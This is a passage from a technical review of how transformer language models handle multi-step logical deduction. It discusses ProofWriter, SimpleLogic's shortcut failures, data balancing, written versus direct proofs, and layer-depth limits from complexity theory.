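| 3 | 86.8 | 90.4 | 93.5 | 97.1 |
| 4 | 82.8 | 88.9 | 91.5 | 96.5 |
| 5 | 79.0 | 87.8 | 89.5 | 86.4 |

The closed-world prediction is too low partly because 95.4% is a poor estimate of how often a single step succeeds. The iterated method answers a provable question correctly only if the model generates the fact in question, which it does for 99.8% of depth-1 questions and 98.9% of depth-5 questions. Most of the wrong proofs therefore reach the right fact but cite sentences that don't match any accepted proof. The model also derives everything it can in no fixed order, so it may reach a depth-1 fact by a longer route, and the depth-1 error rate can then include mistakes from several steps.

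Another test gives a better estimate of the model's accuracy per step. Tafjord and colleagues checked whether the iterated model found every consequence of a theory and nothing else. It did so for 93.9% of the closed-world theories in the depth-5 dataset, which have 9.8 consequences on average. If the errors are independent, the model gets each new fact right about 99.4% of the time, and five in a row about 97% of the time.

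Errors may also cluster in particular theories. If the model always failed on 4.6% of theories, perhaps because of one awkward rule, and never failed on the rest, it would get five-step proofs right as often as one-step proofs. PRover's errors do cluster. If it found each of seven links independently with probability 6/7, only 34% of its depth-5 proofs would be perfect, but 65.1% are. *multiPRover* (2021) also reports that 23% of depth-5 questions have more than one correct proof, which gives a system more ways to match one.

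The number of steps doesn't explain the difference. A branching proof has more rule applications than levels, so counting them all would lower the prediction and widen the gap.

In the open-world results, proof accuracy drops abruptly between depths 4 and 5, by ten points, to below the prediction. Answer accuracy only falls from 99.1% to 98.8%, so at depth 5 the model still almost always reaches the right answer but more often fails to give a correct proof.

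Errors can also make later errors more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested this on long tasks by putting mistakes into a model's history and measuring its accuracy on a later turn. Accuracy fell as the number of mistakes rose, even in larger models. Models that reasoned before each response did not show the effect. ProofWriter's iterated model could have a similar problem. In training, the program adds only true facts to the theory, but at test time a false conclusion stays there for every later call to use. Such conclusions are rare, because the model's success rate is over 99% per fact.

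### Longer chains in the iterated model's training data

The comparison at unseen depths is not entirely even, because the two models trained on different kinds of data. The single-pass model trained on questions, none of them beyond depth 3. The iterated model trained on theories, about 5,000 from the depth-3 dataset and roughly a fifth of those in the shallower datasets. Its training sequences continue until a theory has no consequences left, however deep those consequences are.

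Some theories in these datasets have much deeper consequences, up to depth 8 in the closed world. If the iterated model's training sample included any such theories, the model would have been trained on the fifth step of a chain, with the first four conclusions already in its input. Its training therefore probably covered depth 5 in a way that the single-pass model's training did not.

It is hard to tell how much this helped, because the published statistics give only the maximum depth for each dataset, not how many theories come close to it. Theories in the depth-3 dataset average 5.1 consequences, so long chains can't be very common. Long chains also matter less for the iterated model, since the fifth step is a single rule application like the first. A stricter test would remove every training theory with a consequence deeper than 3.

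### Forward and backward proofs

Gontier, Sinha and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Systematic Generalization in Neural Proof Generation with Transformers*, tested a less favourable case, in which the model writes the whole proof itself without ever starting afresh. The questions are about family relations. For example, given that Natasha is Betty's granddaughter, Gregorio is Natasha's brother and Florence is Gregorio's sister, the model has to work out how Florence is related to Betty. The input contains only facts, so the model has to learn the rules in training. These rules, such as that a grandson's sister is a granddaughter, are the same for every question.

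One study trained small transformers on 300,000 problems with proofs of one, three or five steps, and tested them on proofs of one to nine steps. Separate models learned to write different kinds of proof. In one example, a forward proof first derives that Gregorio is Betty's grandson and then that Florence is her granddaughter, while a backward proof puts these steps in the opposite order. A short proof has only the steps it needs, while a long one also includes other facts that the model can derive along the way. Another model wrote "none" in place of a proof before answering.

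All the models did much worse on proofs longer than five steps. Forward proofs were easier to write correctly, but backward proofs generally led to better answers. On stories written in simple template sentences, the model that wrote no proof tended to beat all the others. A network with 145 million parameters that wrote short backward proofs was no better than one with 2.5 million that wrote none.

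These results make sense because a backward proof begins with the answer. Its first sentence states that Florence is Betty's granddaughter before the model has derived that Gregorio is Betty's grandson. The model therefore has to do most of the inference before it writes anything, as it does when it answers directly. A forward proof could in principle help, but only if its steps are right, and at unseen lengths they rarely were.

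Gontier and colleagues also gave the models the correct proof and asked only for the answer. Accuracy was higher than the no-proof model's at lengths seen in training, but it still fell as the proofs grew longer, even though the models could copy the answer from the proof. They suggest that the models had learned to look for the answer at particular positions. In a forward proof, the answer comes at the end, so a longer proof moves it to a position where the model never had to find it in training. ProofWriter's iterated method avoids this problem in its outputs, because each output is one short step.

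### When a written proof lowers accuracy

A larger and more recent experiment also found cases where models do better by answering directly than by writing a proof first. In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) built PITA, a dataset of over 23 million statements in propositional logic with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. They fine-tuned language models on statements with proofs up to the median length and tested them on statements with longer proofs. One version of each model gave only a verdict, and the other wrote a proof before its verdict.

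They describe each part of the dataset by two measures. *Task depth* is the number of distinct proof states between the statement and the verdict, including those on dead ends. It measures the length of the written search, so it isn't the same as δ. *Task breadth* is the number of different statements with a given number of basic propositions. The title compares broad, shallow parts to a round loaf and narrow, deep ones to a baguette.

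The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts on the longer problems. All the models are from the Qwen2.5-Coder family. Those in the first three rows have 32 billion parameters, and the one in the last row has 7 billion.

| Part of the dataset | Shape | Direct answer | Written proof | Written proof, no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All kinds of statement | Broad | 78.6 | 88.3 | 2.3 |
| Only "if ... then" | Broad | 34.8 | 76.4 | 1.9 |
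| Is p in this list of alternatives? | Narrow | 100 | 96.6 | 3.0 |
| Pigeonhole problems | Narrow, deepest | 83.4 | 36.6 | 49.4 |

In a pigeonhole problem, each pigeon can occupy only certain holes, and the model has to decide whether at least two must share one. The model does badly on these problems when it writes out proofs, mainly because about half of the proofs never reach a verdict. In one example, it copied the correct proof for several thousand tokens, then numbered a state 100 instead of 59. It kept writing until it hit the 32,000-token limit, although the correct proof was much shorter. The model can make such a mistake at many points in a long search, and nothing outside the model corrects it.

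The balance of true and false statements exaggerates some of the differences between direct answers and written proofs. In the "if ... then" part, 99% of training statements are true but 85.7% of test statements are false, so a direct model that has learned to answer True does very badly. If true and false statements count equally, it scores 59.1%, compared with 67% to 70% for written proofs (the range allows for missing verdicts). This shrinks the advantage of written proofs from 42 points to about ten. On the pigeonhole problems, equal weighting gives 90.5% for direct answers and at most 59.4% for written proofs, so direct answers still do better there.

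These results don't show that a single pass can carry out long chains of inference, because the direct answer may not need the proof on these narrow parts. Finding p in a list takes many written steps because the proof works through nested brackets, but attention can compare p with every item at once. The pigeonhole statements come from only 36 sets of conditions, each written with every possible bracketing. The bracketing changes the written search but not whether the statement is true, so a direct model may recognize conditions it has already seen in training.

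Tong and colleagues also tested whether training on proofs improves direct answers. They took models that had learned to write proofs and trained some of them further to give only verdicts. On the broad parts, these models did worse than those that kept writing proofs, with a median of 69% against 82% on the full range of statements. The benefit there seems to come from writing the proof at test time, but many of the written proofs were flawed. In a sample of 100 "if ... then" problems, 59 verdicts were correct, but only 23 came with a trace that Lean accepted throughout and that supported the verdict.

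In a simpler task, length alone can reduce accuracy. A one-layer transformer learns B separate chains of D symbols and must determine whether two symbols belong to the same chain. In the written version, it first lists every symbol in the second symbol's chain, so the answer is yes if the first symbol then appears twice. The model's answer depends on an average over L vectors, where L grows with D. If these are random vectors with H coordinates, a repeated symbol changes the variance of each coordinate of the average only from 1/L to (L + 2)/L². The best possible accuracy is therefore 50% plus a term of order √H/L.

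Doubling the chain length then requires a network four times as wide, compared with twice as wide for direct answers. But having many chains makes direct answers generalize worse to pairs of symbols further apart than those in training, and doesn't affect written ones. Tong and colleagues don't claim that this dilution explains the pigeonhole results, where the main problem is that the model fails to stop. All their models learned from fixed proofs, so the results may not carry over to systems that develop their own written reasoning through reinforcement learning.

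### One reliable step and a growing input

ProofWriter's iterated method and PITA's written proofs both break a problem into steps, but PITA's model does more of the work itself. It has to number the states, return from dead ends and decide when to stop, all within one long text. In ProofWriter, a program stores the facts, restarts the model and assembles the proof, so the model only has to derive one more fact or report that none is left. Solving deeper problems then depends mainly on how reliably the model does this and whether it remains reliable as the theory grows.

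The single inference step seems to transfer well. On the hand-written theories about birds and circuits, the iterated model gets 97.0% of proofs right, compared with 84.5% for a single-pass model trained on deeper questions. But in a closed world, one step can require a long search. To conclude that Erin is big from a rule that anyone who is not kind is big, the model has to rule out that she is kind. That could take a search of any depth, and the iterated model still has to do it in a single pass.

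The input grows by one sentence per call, and theories in the depth-5 dataset can have up to 21 consequences. In a few cases, the input fills the 512 tokens that T5 accepts by default. The number of calls depends on how many consequences the theory has, not on the depth of the query, so even a depth-1 question takes about eleven calls on an average theory from that dataset. Tafjord and colleagues suggest guiding the search or working backwards from the query.

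*Interpretable Proof Generation via Iterative Backward Reasoning* (Qu, Cao and colleagues, 2022) took the second approach. Its model starts from the query and repeatedly chooses a point in the unfinished proof and a fact or rule to attach there. It writes no intermediate sentences, so the input doesn't grow, and it doesn't derive facts about Erin when the query is about Charlie. However, it predicts the answer before it starts the proof, so it still answers directly.

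## Statistical shortcuts and the loss of accuracy on deep proofs

When a model gives only an answer, its score is often the only evidence of how it reached that answer, and the score can be misleading. Zhang and colleagues trained BERT on randomly generated problems with proofs of up to six steps, and it answered 95.5% of new depth-6 problems correctly. On depth-6 problems generated by a second method, with the same vocabulary and the same kind of rules, the same model scored 57.3%.

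### Two ways to generate the same kind of problem

Their problem space, SimpleLogic, leaves out almost everything that makes language difficult. Every problem is about one person, Alice, and uses 5 to 30 attributes from a list of 150 adjectives, with at most four rules per attribute and a depth between 0 and 6. All sentences follow fixed templates. BERT is large enough for the task, since weights set by hand can solve every problem in the space.

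Picking problems uniformly from this space doesn't work, because far more of the possible problems have many rules than few. Over 99.99% of the problems would have 30 attributes and 120 rules. Zhang and colleagues therefore wrote two other samplers.

The *rule-first* sampler chooses how many attributes, facts and rules a problem will have, fills them in at random, and picks a random query. Forward chaining then gives the answer.

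The *label-first* sampler arranges the attributes in levels and labels each one true or false at random before generating any rules. It then gives every attribute above the bottom level a rule whose conditions come from the level below and have the same label as that attribute. Next, it adds random rules, rejecting any that would derive a false attribute from true ones. The true attributes on the bottom level become the facts.

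Suppose the bottom level has "cold" (true) and "rich" (false), and the next level has "kind" (true) and "loud" (false). The sampler might generate the rules "Cold people are kind" and "Rich people are loud", with the fact that Alice is cold. Rules then lead to both "Alice is kind" and "Alice is loud", but the second requires Alice to be rich, which isn't a fact. With six levels, the chain of rules leading to an unprovable query can be as long as a real proof.

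Rule-first problems contain fewer such decoys, so a model can often use the number of rules that lead to the query to guess whether it is provable. In their own versions of the two datasets, Vompa and Tammet found that the number of rules that conclude the query has a correlation of 0.49 with provability in the rule-first data, but only 0.09 in the label-first data. For the number of facts, the correlation is 0.12 in the rule-first data and −0.17 in the label-first data. A shortcut that helps on data from one sampler can therefore be useless or harmful on data from the other.

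The table gives BERT's accuracy at each depth, in percent. The last row uses an altered label-first sampler that gives queries more alternative proofs.

| Trained on | Tested on | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-first | Rule-first | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
| Rule-first | Label-first | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
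| Label-first | Label-first | 100 | 100 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-first | Rule-first | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 |
| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 98.8 | 98.1 | 95.6 |
| Both | Altered label-first | 98.1 | 97.2 | 92.5 | 80.3 | 65.8 | 55.6 | 55.2 |

After training on label-first problems, the network gets 99.0% of them right at depth 6, so they aren't too hard for it. Training on both samplers doesn't prevent the loss of accuracy, because a small change to one of them brings accuracy at depth 6 back down to 55.2%. Enström, Kjellberg and Johansson (2024) repeated the main experiment in *Reasoning in Transformers* and got the same pattern, with 50.0% accuracy at depth 6 when they trained on rule-first problems and tested on label-first ones.

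Zhang and colleagues conclude that BERT had not learned to reason, since the correct method is the same for every sampler. But accuracy in the second row stays above 99% up to depth 2 and is still 96% at depth 3, so the rule-first model has probably learned something general about short proofs and relies on weaker evidence for longer ones.

### Falling accuracy at familiar depths

The model had trained on problems of every depth in the table, drawn from a dataset with 80,000 problems per depth. Unseen depth therefore can't explain the drop in the second row, even though it looks just like a failure to generalize to deeper proofs.

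A more likely explanation is that the model relies more on shortcuts as proofs get longer. On a depth-1 problem, it can check whether one rule connects the facts to the query. At depth 6, an exact check takes six dependent steps, and training rewards any easily computed hint that improves the guess. The more the model relies on these hints, the more its accuracy falls when a new sampler makes them unreliable. If an experiment increases the depth and changes the sampler at the same time, its results can't show which change caused a drop in accuracy.

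Staying with one generator doesn't fully solve this, because deep problems also differ from shallow ones in other ways. Vompa and Tammet found that the number of proofs in random theories falls exponentially with depth, so building a dataset with equal numbers at each depth requires selecting unusual theories, which tend to have more rules. Depth can also be confounded with input length. In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026), the input contains only sentences that the proof uses, and the correlation between input length and proof depth is 0.97. To separate the two, the researchers also asked about intermediate conclusions of each proof while keeping the input the same. Length and depth each lowered accuracy, with estimated effects on the log-odds of a right answer of −0.54 for length and −0.36 for depth. Depth therefore matters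 in itself, but a plain curve of accuracy against depth overstates its effect.

A change in the statistics of the data can also raise accuracy. The model trained on label-first problems does better on rule-first problems at depth 6 (69.2%) than at depth 2 (53.0%), which would be odd if depth were the main obstacle. In the rule-first data that Enström and colleagues used, the share of queries with no proof rises from about 20% at depth 0 to 76% at depth 6, so a model that always answered False would score 76% at depth 6.

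One of their own models comes close to doing that. Trained on label-first problems, it got 76.5% of the depth-6 rule-first problems right but recognized only 3% of the provable queries among them. So accuracy at a given depth means little unless we also know the share of True and False answers at that depth.

### Why the number of rules gives answers away

In the theory about Nora and Omar, "Omar is big" has no proof. Adding the rule "Cold people are young" makes Omar young, therefore kind, and therefore smart, but he still isn't quiet. Adding "Rough people are quiet" too makes him quiet, and "Omar is big" then has a proof. No added rule can undo the proof that Nora is big, because all the sentences it uses are still there.

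Adding rules can make an unprovable query provable, but it cannot make a provable query unprovable. This property, called monotonicity, holds in SimpleLogic because the rules contain no "not". Under negation as failure, a proof can rely on a statement being unprovable, so a new rule that makes the statement provable invalidates the proof.

In almost any randomly generated dataset, monotonicity makes the number of rules a good predictor of whether a query is provable. Among the rule-first problems, 49.9% of queries are provable when there are 38 rules, and 92.7% are when there are 80. More facts also make a proof more likely, while more conditions per rule make one less likely because each rule is harder to satisfy.

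In RuleTaker, the number of rules doesn't hint at the answer, because all questions about a theory share the same rules and are split roughly equally between True and False. *RobustLR* (2022) deliberately controls this balance within each theory by combining label-first sampling with negated statements. Neither design removes hints that depend on the query, such as how many rules conclude it. SimpleLogic's failures therefore don't show that the RuleTaker models counted rules, but those models may have used other regularities.

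### The cost of balancing the data

Zhang and colleagues tried to remove the hint from their rule-first data by discarding problems until half the queries were provable for each number of rules. Discarding from the existing data alone would have left only 339 of the 2,322 problems with 80 rules, compared with 6,822 of the 6,860 with 38 rules, so the model would have seen very few large theories. To keep the original mix of sizes, they had to generate many more problems and select from those.

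If a fraction p of the problems with some feature are provable, building a balanced set of the same size requires generating about 0.5/(1 − p) times as many problems, because only 1 − p of those generated are unprovable and these must fill half the set. Balancing theories with up to 110 rules would have taken more than 100 times the original data, so the researchers stopped at 80 rules, which took ten times the original data and covered 90% of the problems.

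A model trained on the original rule-first data scored 88.3% on the balanced problems at depth 6, down from 95.5%, so it must have been using the number of rules. Training on the balanced data instead raised accuracy on label-first problems at depth 6 from 57.3% to 68.1%, but this partial repair left most of the gap.

Balancing several features at once quickly becomes impractical, because each additional feature makes the answer more predictable:

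| Problems with | Provable (%) | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 90.8 | 5.5 times |
| and an average of 2.65 to 2.75 attributes per sentence | 97.5 | 20 times |
| and 58 rules | 99.1 | 55.6 times |

These figures are lower bounds for a single combination of values, and some other combinations are probably even more lopsided. There is also no complete list of features to balance, because any property that a network can compute from the input might predict the answer, including combinations of features that no researcher has thought of.

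Another approach is to generate harder problems. *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability* (2021) drew problems from the region where random logic puzzles change from mostly solvable to mostly unsolvable. Near that point, the number of constraints is a poor predictor of the answer. Models trained on naively sampled problems were almost as fragile as models trained on deliberately biased ones, so it is risky to assume that random data is neutral.

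### Balancing by the wrong depth

Researchers can also create a shortcut while trying to remove one. To stop depth from predicting the answer, they include both provable and unprovable queries at every depth. But the depth of an unprovable query depends on how they measure it, as it did for "Omar is big".

Suppose a theory has the rules "Red people are round", "Round people are nice" and "Nice people are calm", and nothing makes Alice red. A backward search from "Alice is calm" fails after three rules, so the backward measure gives the query depth 3. Forward-chaining derives nothing from these rules, so the forward depth is 0 if no other rule applies. A provable depth-3 query always needs three rounds of forward-chaining. If the depth-3 group includes both provable and unprovable queries like these, a model can tell them apart by how far forward-chaining gets, without using the query.

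To avoid this, Vompa and Tammet balanced their data by the forward measure, with 50,000 training problems for each combination of depth and answer. This also removes the excess of False answers at greater depths.

A smaller asymmetry remains between provable and unprovable problems. At depth 3, an unprovable problem stops producing new facts after exactly three rounds, while the theory behind a provable query can keep producing them after that. The total number of rounds may therefore still correlate with the answer.

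### Training on single steps

Because balancing the data is difficult, some researchers change what the model has to learn. Enström and colleagues added proofs to SimpleLogic and trained two versions of BART, a text-generating transformer about the size of BERT. One version writes a whole proof and then the answer. The other works step by step, like ProofWriter's iterated method, but only picks the next rule or decides to stop, and a program draws the conclusions. The table shows accuracy at depth 6 when the training and test problems came from different samplers.

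| Training → test | BERT, direct answer | Whole proof | Single steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-first → label-first | 50.0 | 63.4 | 100 |
| Label-first → rule-first | 69.9 | 76.5 | 99.5 |

Writing whole proofs doesn't get rid of the shortcuts. The whole-proof model in the second row found only 3% of provable queries. The shortcuts are much less useful to a model that picks single steps, because the total number of rules doesn't help it decide which rule applies next.

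The comparison isn't entirely fair, because splitting the proofs turned 840,000 problems into nearly four million training examples, and the program does part of the task. The few remaining errors have other causes. In one case, the model stopped after proving that someone was adorable, when the query asked whether they were cute. Because the model doesn't answer directly with this method, the results can't show whether it could do the same in a single pass without shortcuts.

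### Three aids for the direct answer

Vompa and Tammet tested three ways to improve the direct answer, separately and together. They trained small eight-layer transformers from scratch on rule-first problems up to depth 6, then tested the models on problems from both samplers at depths up to 12. The input uses symbols instead of English, and labels mark each symbol as a fact, a condition, a conclusion or the query, so misread sentences can't explain a failure. Their main version has attention layers but no MLPs, and about 2.2 million parameters.

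To make **matched pairs**, a program creates a partner for each training problem with the opposite answer and nearly the same surface features. For example, replacing "Young people are kind" with "Smart people are kind" in the Nora theory would create such a partner. Proving that Nora is kind would then require proving that she is smart, which would itself require proving that she is kind, so "Nora is big" would have no proof. The numbers of facts, rules and conditions would stay the same.

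Rule-first problems often need more than one change. The program removes rules or facts one at a time, choosing removals that keep the theory deep, and usually adds a harmless replacement for each. To make an unprovable query provable, it adds a rule that completes a proof and removes another rule with the same conclusion.

This should discourage shortcuts, at least in a model that adds up surface features φ with weights w. If the totals for the two problems in a pair must differ by at least ε, and their features differ by Δφ, then ‖w‖ ≥ ε/‖Δφ‖. A tiny difference in features therefore requires very large weights, which the training procedure penalizes. A transformer is not limited to such sums, so it could learn to recognize the altered problems and keep using the shortcuts on the rest.

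The pairs weaken the hints considerably. In the combined rule-first data, the correlation between the answer and the number of rules falls from 0.28 to 0.02. The correlation between the answer and the number of rules that conclude the query falls from 0.49 to 0.13, so some of that hint remains.

Gaskell and colleagues had tried something similar with RuleTaker by training their RoBERTa model further on the altered problems that had fooled it. Accuracy on a set of altered problems rose from 71.4% to 96.9%, and accuracy on ordinary questions rose slightly. Those figures cover only one attacker's edits, and a new attacker might find other weaknesses.

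**Full visibility.** The mixed attention mask replaces the causal one, so the order of the rules no longer matters.

In **joint training**, the model learns both to answer a problem directly and to write out the forward-chaining steps for it. Both outputs can attend to the problem but not to each other, so the direct answer can't copy from the steps. Learning to write the steps can improve the direct answer only through the shared weights, by pushing them towards proving intermediate facts.

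### Accuracy at depths 7 to 12

The next table shows the percentage of correct answers on problems with up to 30 attributes, the same limit as in training. Half the queries are provable, so guessing would score 50%.

| Output and training aids | Rule-first, depth 0–6 | Rule-first, depth 7–12 | Label-first, depth 0–6 | Label-first, depth 7–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, none | 87.9 | 77.1 | 56.8 | 48.2 |
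| Direct, matched pairs only | 55.7 | 46.4 | 58.2 | 50.6 |
| Direct, visibility and joint training | 98.4 | 73.6 | 81.0 | 55.4 |
| Direct, all three | 98.4 | 72.9 | 85.7 | 62.7 |
| Written, none | 95.4 | 77.5 | 81.1 | 64.9 |
| Written, all three | 99.9 | 96.8 | 97.4 | 87.1 |

With all three aids, direct answers on the training sampler are almost perfect up to depth 6, but their accuracy drops to 72.9% on deeper problems. With written reasoning, accuracy drops only from 99.9% to 96.8%. The aids raise the accuracy of direct answers to label-first problems from 56.8% to 85.7% at familiar depths, but beyond depth 6 these answers are only moderately better than guessing.

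Surprisingly, the model with no aids does better on rule-first problems beyond its training depth limit (77.1%, first row) than the model with all three. This probably isn't just luck in one training run. The four versions that Vompa and Tammet trained without matched pairs or joint training all scored between 77% and 79% on these problems, while the eight versions with joint training scored between 71% and 76%.

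On label-first problems of the same depths, however, the model with no aids scores 48.2%, no better than guessing. If it had learned a general method for proofs of seven or more steps, it should beat guessing on these problems too. Its 77.1% on rule-first problems must therefore come mostly from regularities of the rule-first sampler that continue beyond depth 6. The model with all three aids relies less on those regularities, so they help it less when a proof is too deep for it.

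So even a fairly good score at unseen depths can be poor evidence of reasoning if the test problems come from the training generator. The size of the drop in accuracy is no more reliable. On rule-first problems, the plain model loses 11 points beyond depth 6 and the aided model loses more than 25, yet the aided model is far more accurate on three of the four groups of problems. RuleTaker's depth-5 result also came from problems made by the training generator. Its 97.6% is much higher, and the experiment with deleted sentences supports it, but the score alone can't rule out statistical shortcuts.

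### What the matched pairs change

The model learns almost nothing when trained on matched pairs with no other aid, scoring 55.7% even on rule-first problems of familiar depths. The same eight layers reach 98.4% with the other two aids, so the network is capable of much more. The statistical hints apparently gave the model an easy way to make progress in training, and without them it needs other guidance. *Deductive Logic in Language Models* (2025) reports a similar result for small models trained without written steps, which learned the paper's two deduction tasks only when biases in the generated data allowed shortcuts.

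Joint training can provide that guidance. Averaged over all the versions, it raises the accuracy of direct answers on label-first problems up to depth 6 by about 19 points, more than either of the other aids. When the model already has joint training and full visibility, adding matched pairs makes no difference on rule-first problems up to depth 6 but improves accuracy on label-first ones.

The pairs also double the training data, so Vompa and Tammet ran a fairer comparison with the same number of examples and three runs of each version. On label-first problems, the pairs raised average accuracy from 76.9% to 85.1% up to depth 6 and from 54.5% to 61.9% at depths 7 to 12. On rule-first problems at depths 7 to 12, the average fell from 75.1% to 71.8%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Removing shortcuts thus helped the model with problems from a different generator but didn't teach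 it to continue a proof well past the depths it had practised.

Eight layers may be too few for proofs this deep. A network that carries out one round of forward-chaining per layer can't finish a twelve-step proof in eight layers, however well it has learned the step, and versions with many more layers do considerably better at these depths. The drop to 72.9% therefore reflects both a failure to generalize and too few layers. Accuracy also depends on the type of problem. On an altered label-first sampler with more circular rules, which it had never trained on, the eight-layer model with all three aids scored 82.8% at depths 7 to 12.

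Written reasoning also loses accuracy when problems grow in both size and depth. With up to 60 attributes, twice the training limit, written reasoning with all three aids still gets 95.4% of rule-first problems right up to depth 6. At depths 7 to 12 it gets 75.2%, almost the same as the direct answer's 74.9%, and on label-first problems it gets 60.8%. These tests stop at twice the training depth limit. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) trained language models on synthetic problems with reinforcement learning, and even the models trained on the deepest problems fell to chance at about three times their training depth.

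## How many layers a proof of a given depth needs

Whether eight layers are enough for a twelve-step proof depends on how much of the proof each layer can complete. If each layer does one round of forward-chaining, a proof of depth δ needs about δ layers. If the layers merge rules instead, a long chain may need only about log₂ δ layers, but merging works far better for rules with one condition than for rules with several.

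### A BERT with weights set by hand

Zhang and colleagues set the weights of a BERT by hand so that a model with n layers solves every SimpleLogic problem that needs at most n − 2 steps. Their twelve-layer version solves all problems up to depth 10.

Each attribute has a fixed random vector, called its signature, that is clearly different from those of other attributes. The first layer gathers each rule into the hidden state of the separator token that follows it. That hidden state then holds the signatures of up to three conditions and the conclusion, each with a truth value beside it. Rules with fewer than three conditions get dummy conditions that are always true, and a fact becomes a rule whose conditions are all dummies.

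Each middle layer then performs one round of forward-chaining, in two parts:

- **Attention** finds out which conditions hold. Three heads work in parallel, one per condition. Each head compares its condition's signature with the conclusions of all the rules and copies the truth value of the best match, preferring a proved conclusion to an unproved one. The copied value is at least 0.8 if some rule has already proved the condition and at most 0.2 if none has.
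- **The MLP** applies the rule. It adds the three copied values to get a sum s, and sets the truth value of the conclusion to 10 × [ReLU(s − 2.3) − ReLU(s − 2.4)], where ReLU(x) is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise.

If all three conditions hold, s is at least 2.4 and the formula gives 1. If one is missing, s is at most 2.2 and the formula gives 0. The rule "If someone is rough and kind then they are smart" has only two conditions, so the third is a dummy. Before the network has proved "rough" and "kind", s is at most 1.4, so "smart" stays false. "Smart" becomes true in the round after the network proves them.

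The first token of the input holds the rule "if Q then Q", where Q is the query, so that token takes on the query's truth value. The last layer passes this value to the output. The theorem counts chaining only in the layers between the first and the last, which gives n − 2.

This method cannot skip a round by doing more work in parallel within a layer, because a rule can be applied only after all its conditions are proved.

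### Merging rules before applying them

Given the fact A and the rules A→B, B→C, C→D and D→E, the query E has depth 4. The table compares forward chaining with rule composition on this example, assuming a layer can merge two neighbouring rules but not three.

| Layer | Forward-chaining proves | Rule composition produces |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | A→C, B→D, C→E |
| 2 | C | A→E, also A→D and B→E |
| 3 | D | E, by applying A→E to the fact A |
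| 4 | E | |

Composition saves only one layer here, but the saving grows quickly as chains get longer. For a chain of 64 rules, forward-chaining takes 64 layers, while composition takes seven: six to merge the rules and one to apply the result. If each layer applies rules as well as merging them, L layers can reach depth 2ᴸ − 1.

Some of the merged rules are useless. For example, B→E doesn't help, because A→E already leads from the fact to the query. This waste is tolerable with one-condition rules, because each merged rule is an ordered pair of attributes, and a theory with 30 attributes has at most 30 × 29 = 870 of them.

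With several conditions per rule, the waste grows very quickly. Suppose every rule has three conditions and every attribute is the conclusion of four rules. There are 4³ = 64 ways to replace all three conditions of one rule, and each merged rule has up to nine conditions. Each attribute is now the conclusion of 4 × 64 = 256 merged rules. In the next round, a merged rule with nine conditions has 256 ways to replace each one, or 256⁹ (about 5 billion trillion) combinations. With only 30 attributes, many of these would coincide, but there are still over 500 million possible sets of conditions for each conclusion, while forward-chaining only has to keep track of 30 truth values.

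A network could avoid much of this by merging only the relevant rules, in a good order. But Vompa and Tammet point out that finding the best order is NP-hard, so no known method finds it quickly in every case.

### Limits from complexity theory

A theory with only one-condition rules is a directed graph whose points are attributes and whose arrows are rules. A query is provable if a path leads to it from a fact. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) constructs a transformer that decides whether a path connects two points in a graph with n points. The transformer repeats a two-layer block ⌈log₂ n⌉ times and has 18 other layers.

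Each repetition of the block doubles the maximum length of the paths that the network can find. Let B(i, j) mean that the network has found a path from i to j. At the start, B(i, j) is true if there is an arrow from i to j or if i and j are the same point. The block's first layer marks every triple of points (i, k, j) for which B(i, k) and B(k, j) are both true. The second layer then makes B(i, j) true if the first layer marked a triple for any midpoint k.

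With 32 layers, this construction handles any graph with up to 128 points, while a hand-built BERT of the same size follows chains of up to 30 steps. The construction shows that few layers can be enough, but it needs a blank token for each triple of points. For 128 points, that is over two million tokens, more than any ordinary model would use. It also uses an idealized form of attention that ignores everything except the best matches.

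Under standard conjectures, no fixed number of layers is enough to find paths in graphs of every size. A fixed-depth transformer can only compute functions in TC⁰, the class computable by constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits with threshold gates, and most researchers believe that finding paths in a graph lies outside this class. Merrill and Sabharwal also show that widening the network doesn't help unless the width grows faster than any polynomial in the input length.

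Rules with several conditions are harder still. Deduction with these rules, called Horn clauses, is P-complete, which means that any problem solvable in polynomial time translates easily into a Horn problem. An ordinary program can do the deduction step by step in time proportional to the length of the theory. A method that did it in very few parallel steps could be adapted to every other problem in P, and most researchers doubt that such a method exists. Unless it does (that is, unless NC = P), no transformer can solve all Horn problems with a number of layers that grows only as log n, or even as a fixed power of log n.

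These limits concern the worst case as theories grow without bound. A network can still solve every problem up to depth 6, as a hand-built BERT does with eight layers. The limits also don't predict average accuracy. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) points out that even if no constant-depth circuit solves a task on every input, one may still solve it on nearly all of them. Randomly generated theories could be much easier than the hardest ones.

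### Trained networks that match the theory

On tasks that resemble one-condition chains, trained networks need about as many layers as the doubling argument predicts. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) used a task called *k-hop* in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*. For the first hop in the string "baebcabebdea", the model starts from the final "a", finds the previous "a" and reads the letter after it, "b". For the second, it goes from that "b" to the previous "b" and reads the next letter, "c". Each hop depends on the one before, as in a chain of rules.

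A transformer with ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers can provably follow k hops, using one attention head per layer and a width that doesn't grow with the input. If the network stays fairly narrow, the number of layers must also grow at least in proportion to log k, provided a conjecture from distributed computing is true. The conjecture is that machines with limited memory need about log N rounds of messages to tell one ring of N points from two rings of N/2 points each.

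The researchers then trained transformers with two to six layers on a mixture of tasks with up to 16 hops. Four layers were enough for about 4 hops, five for 8 and six for 16, as the formula predicts. Because the training covered all these hop counts, the experiment shows how many layers the task needs but doesn't test whether the networks could handle more hops than they were trained on.

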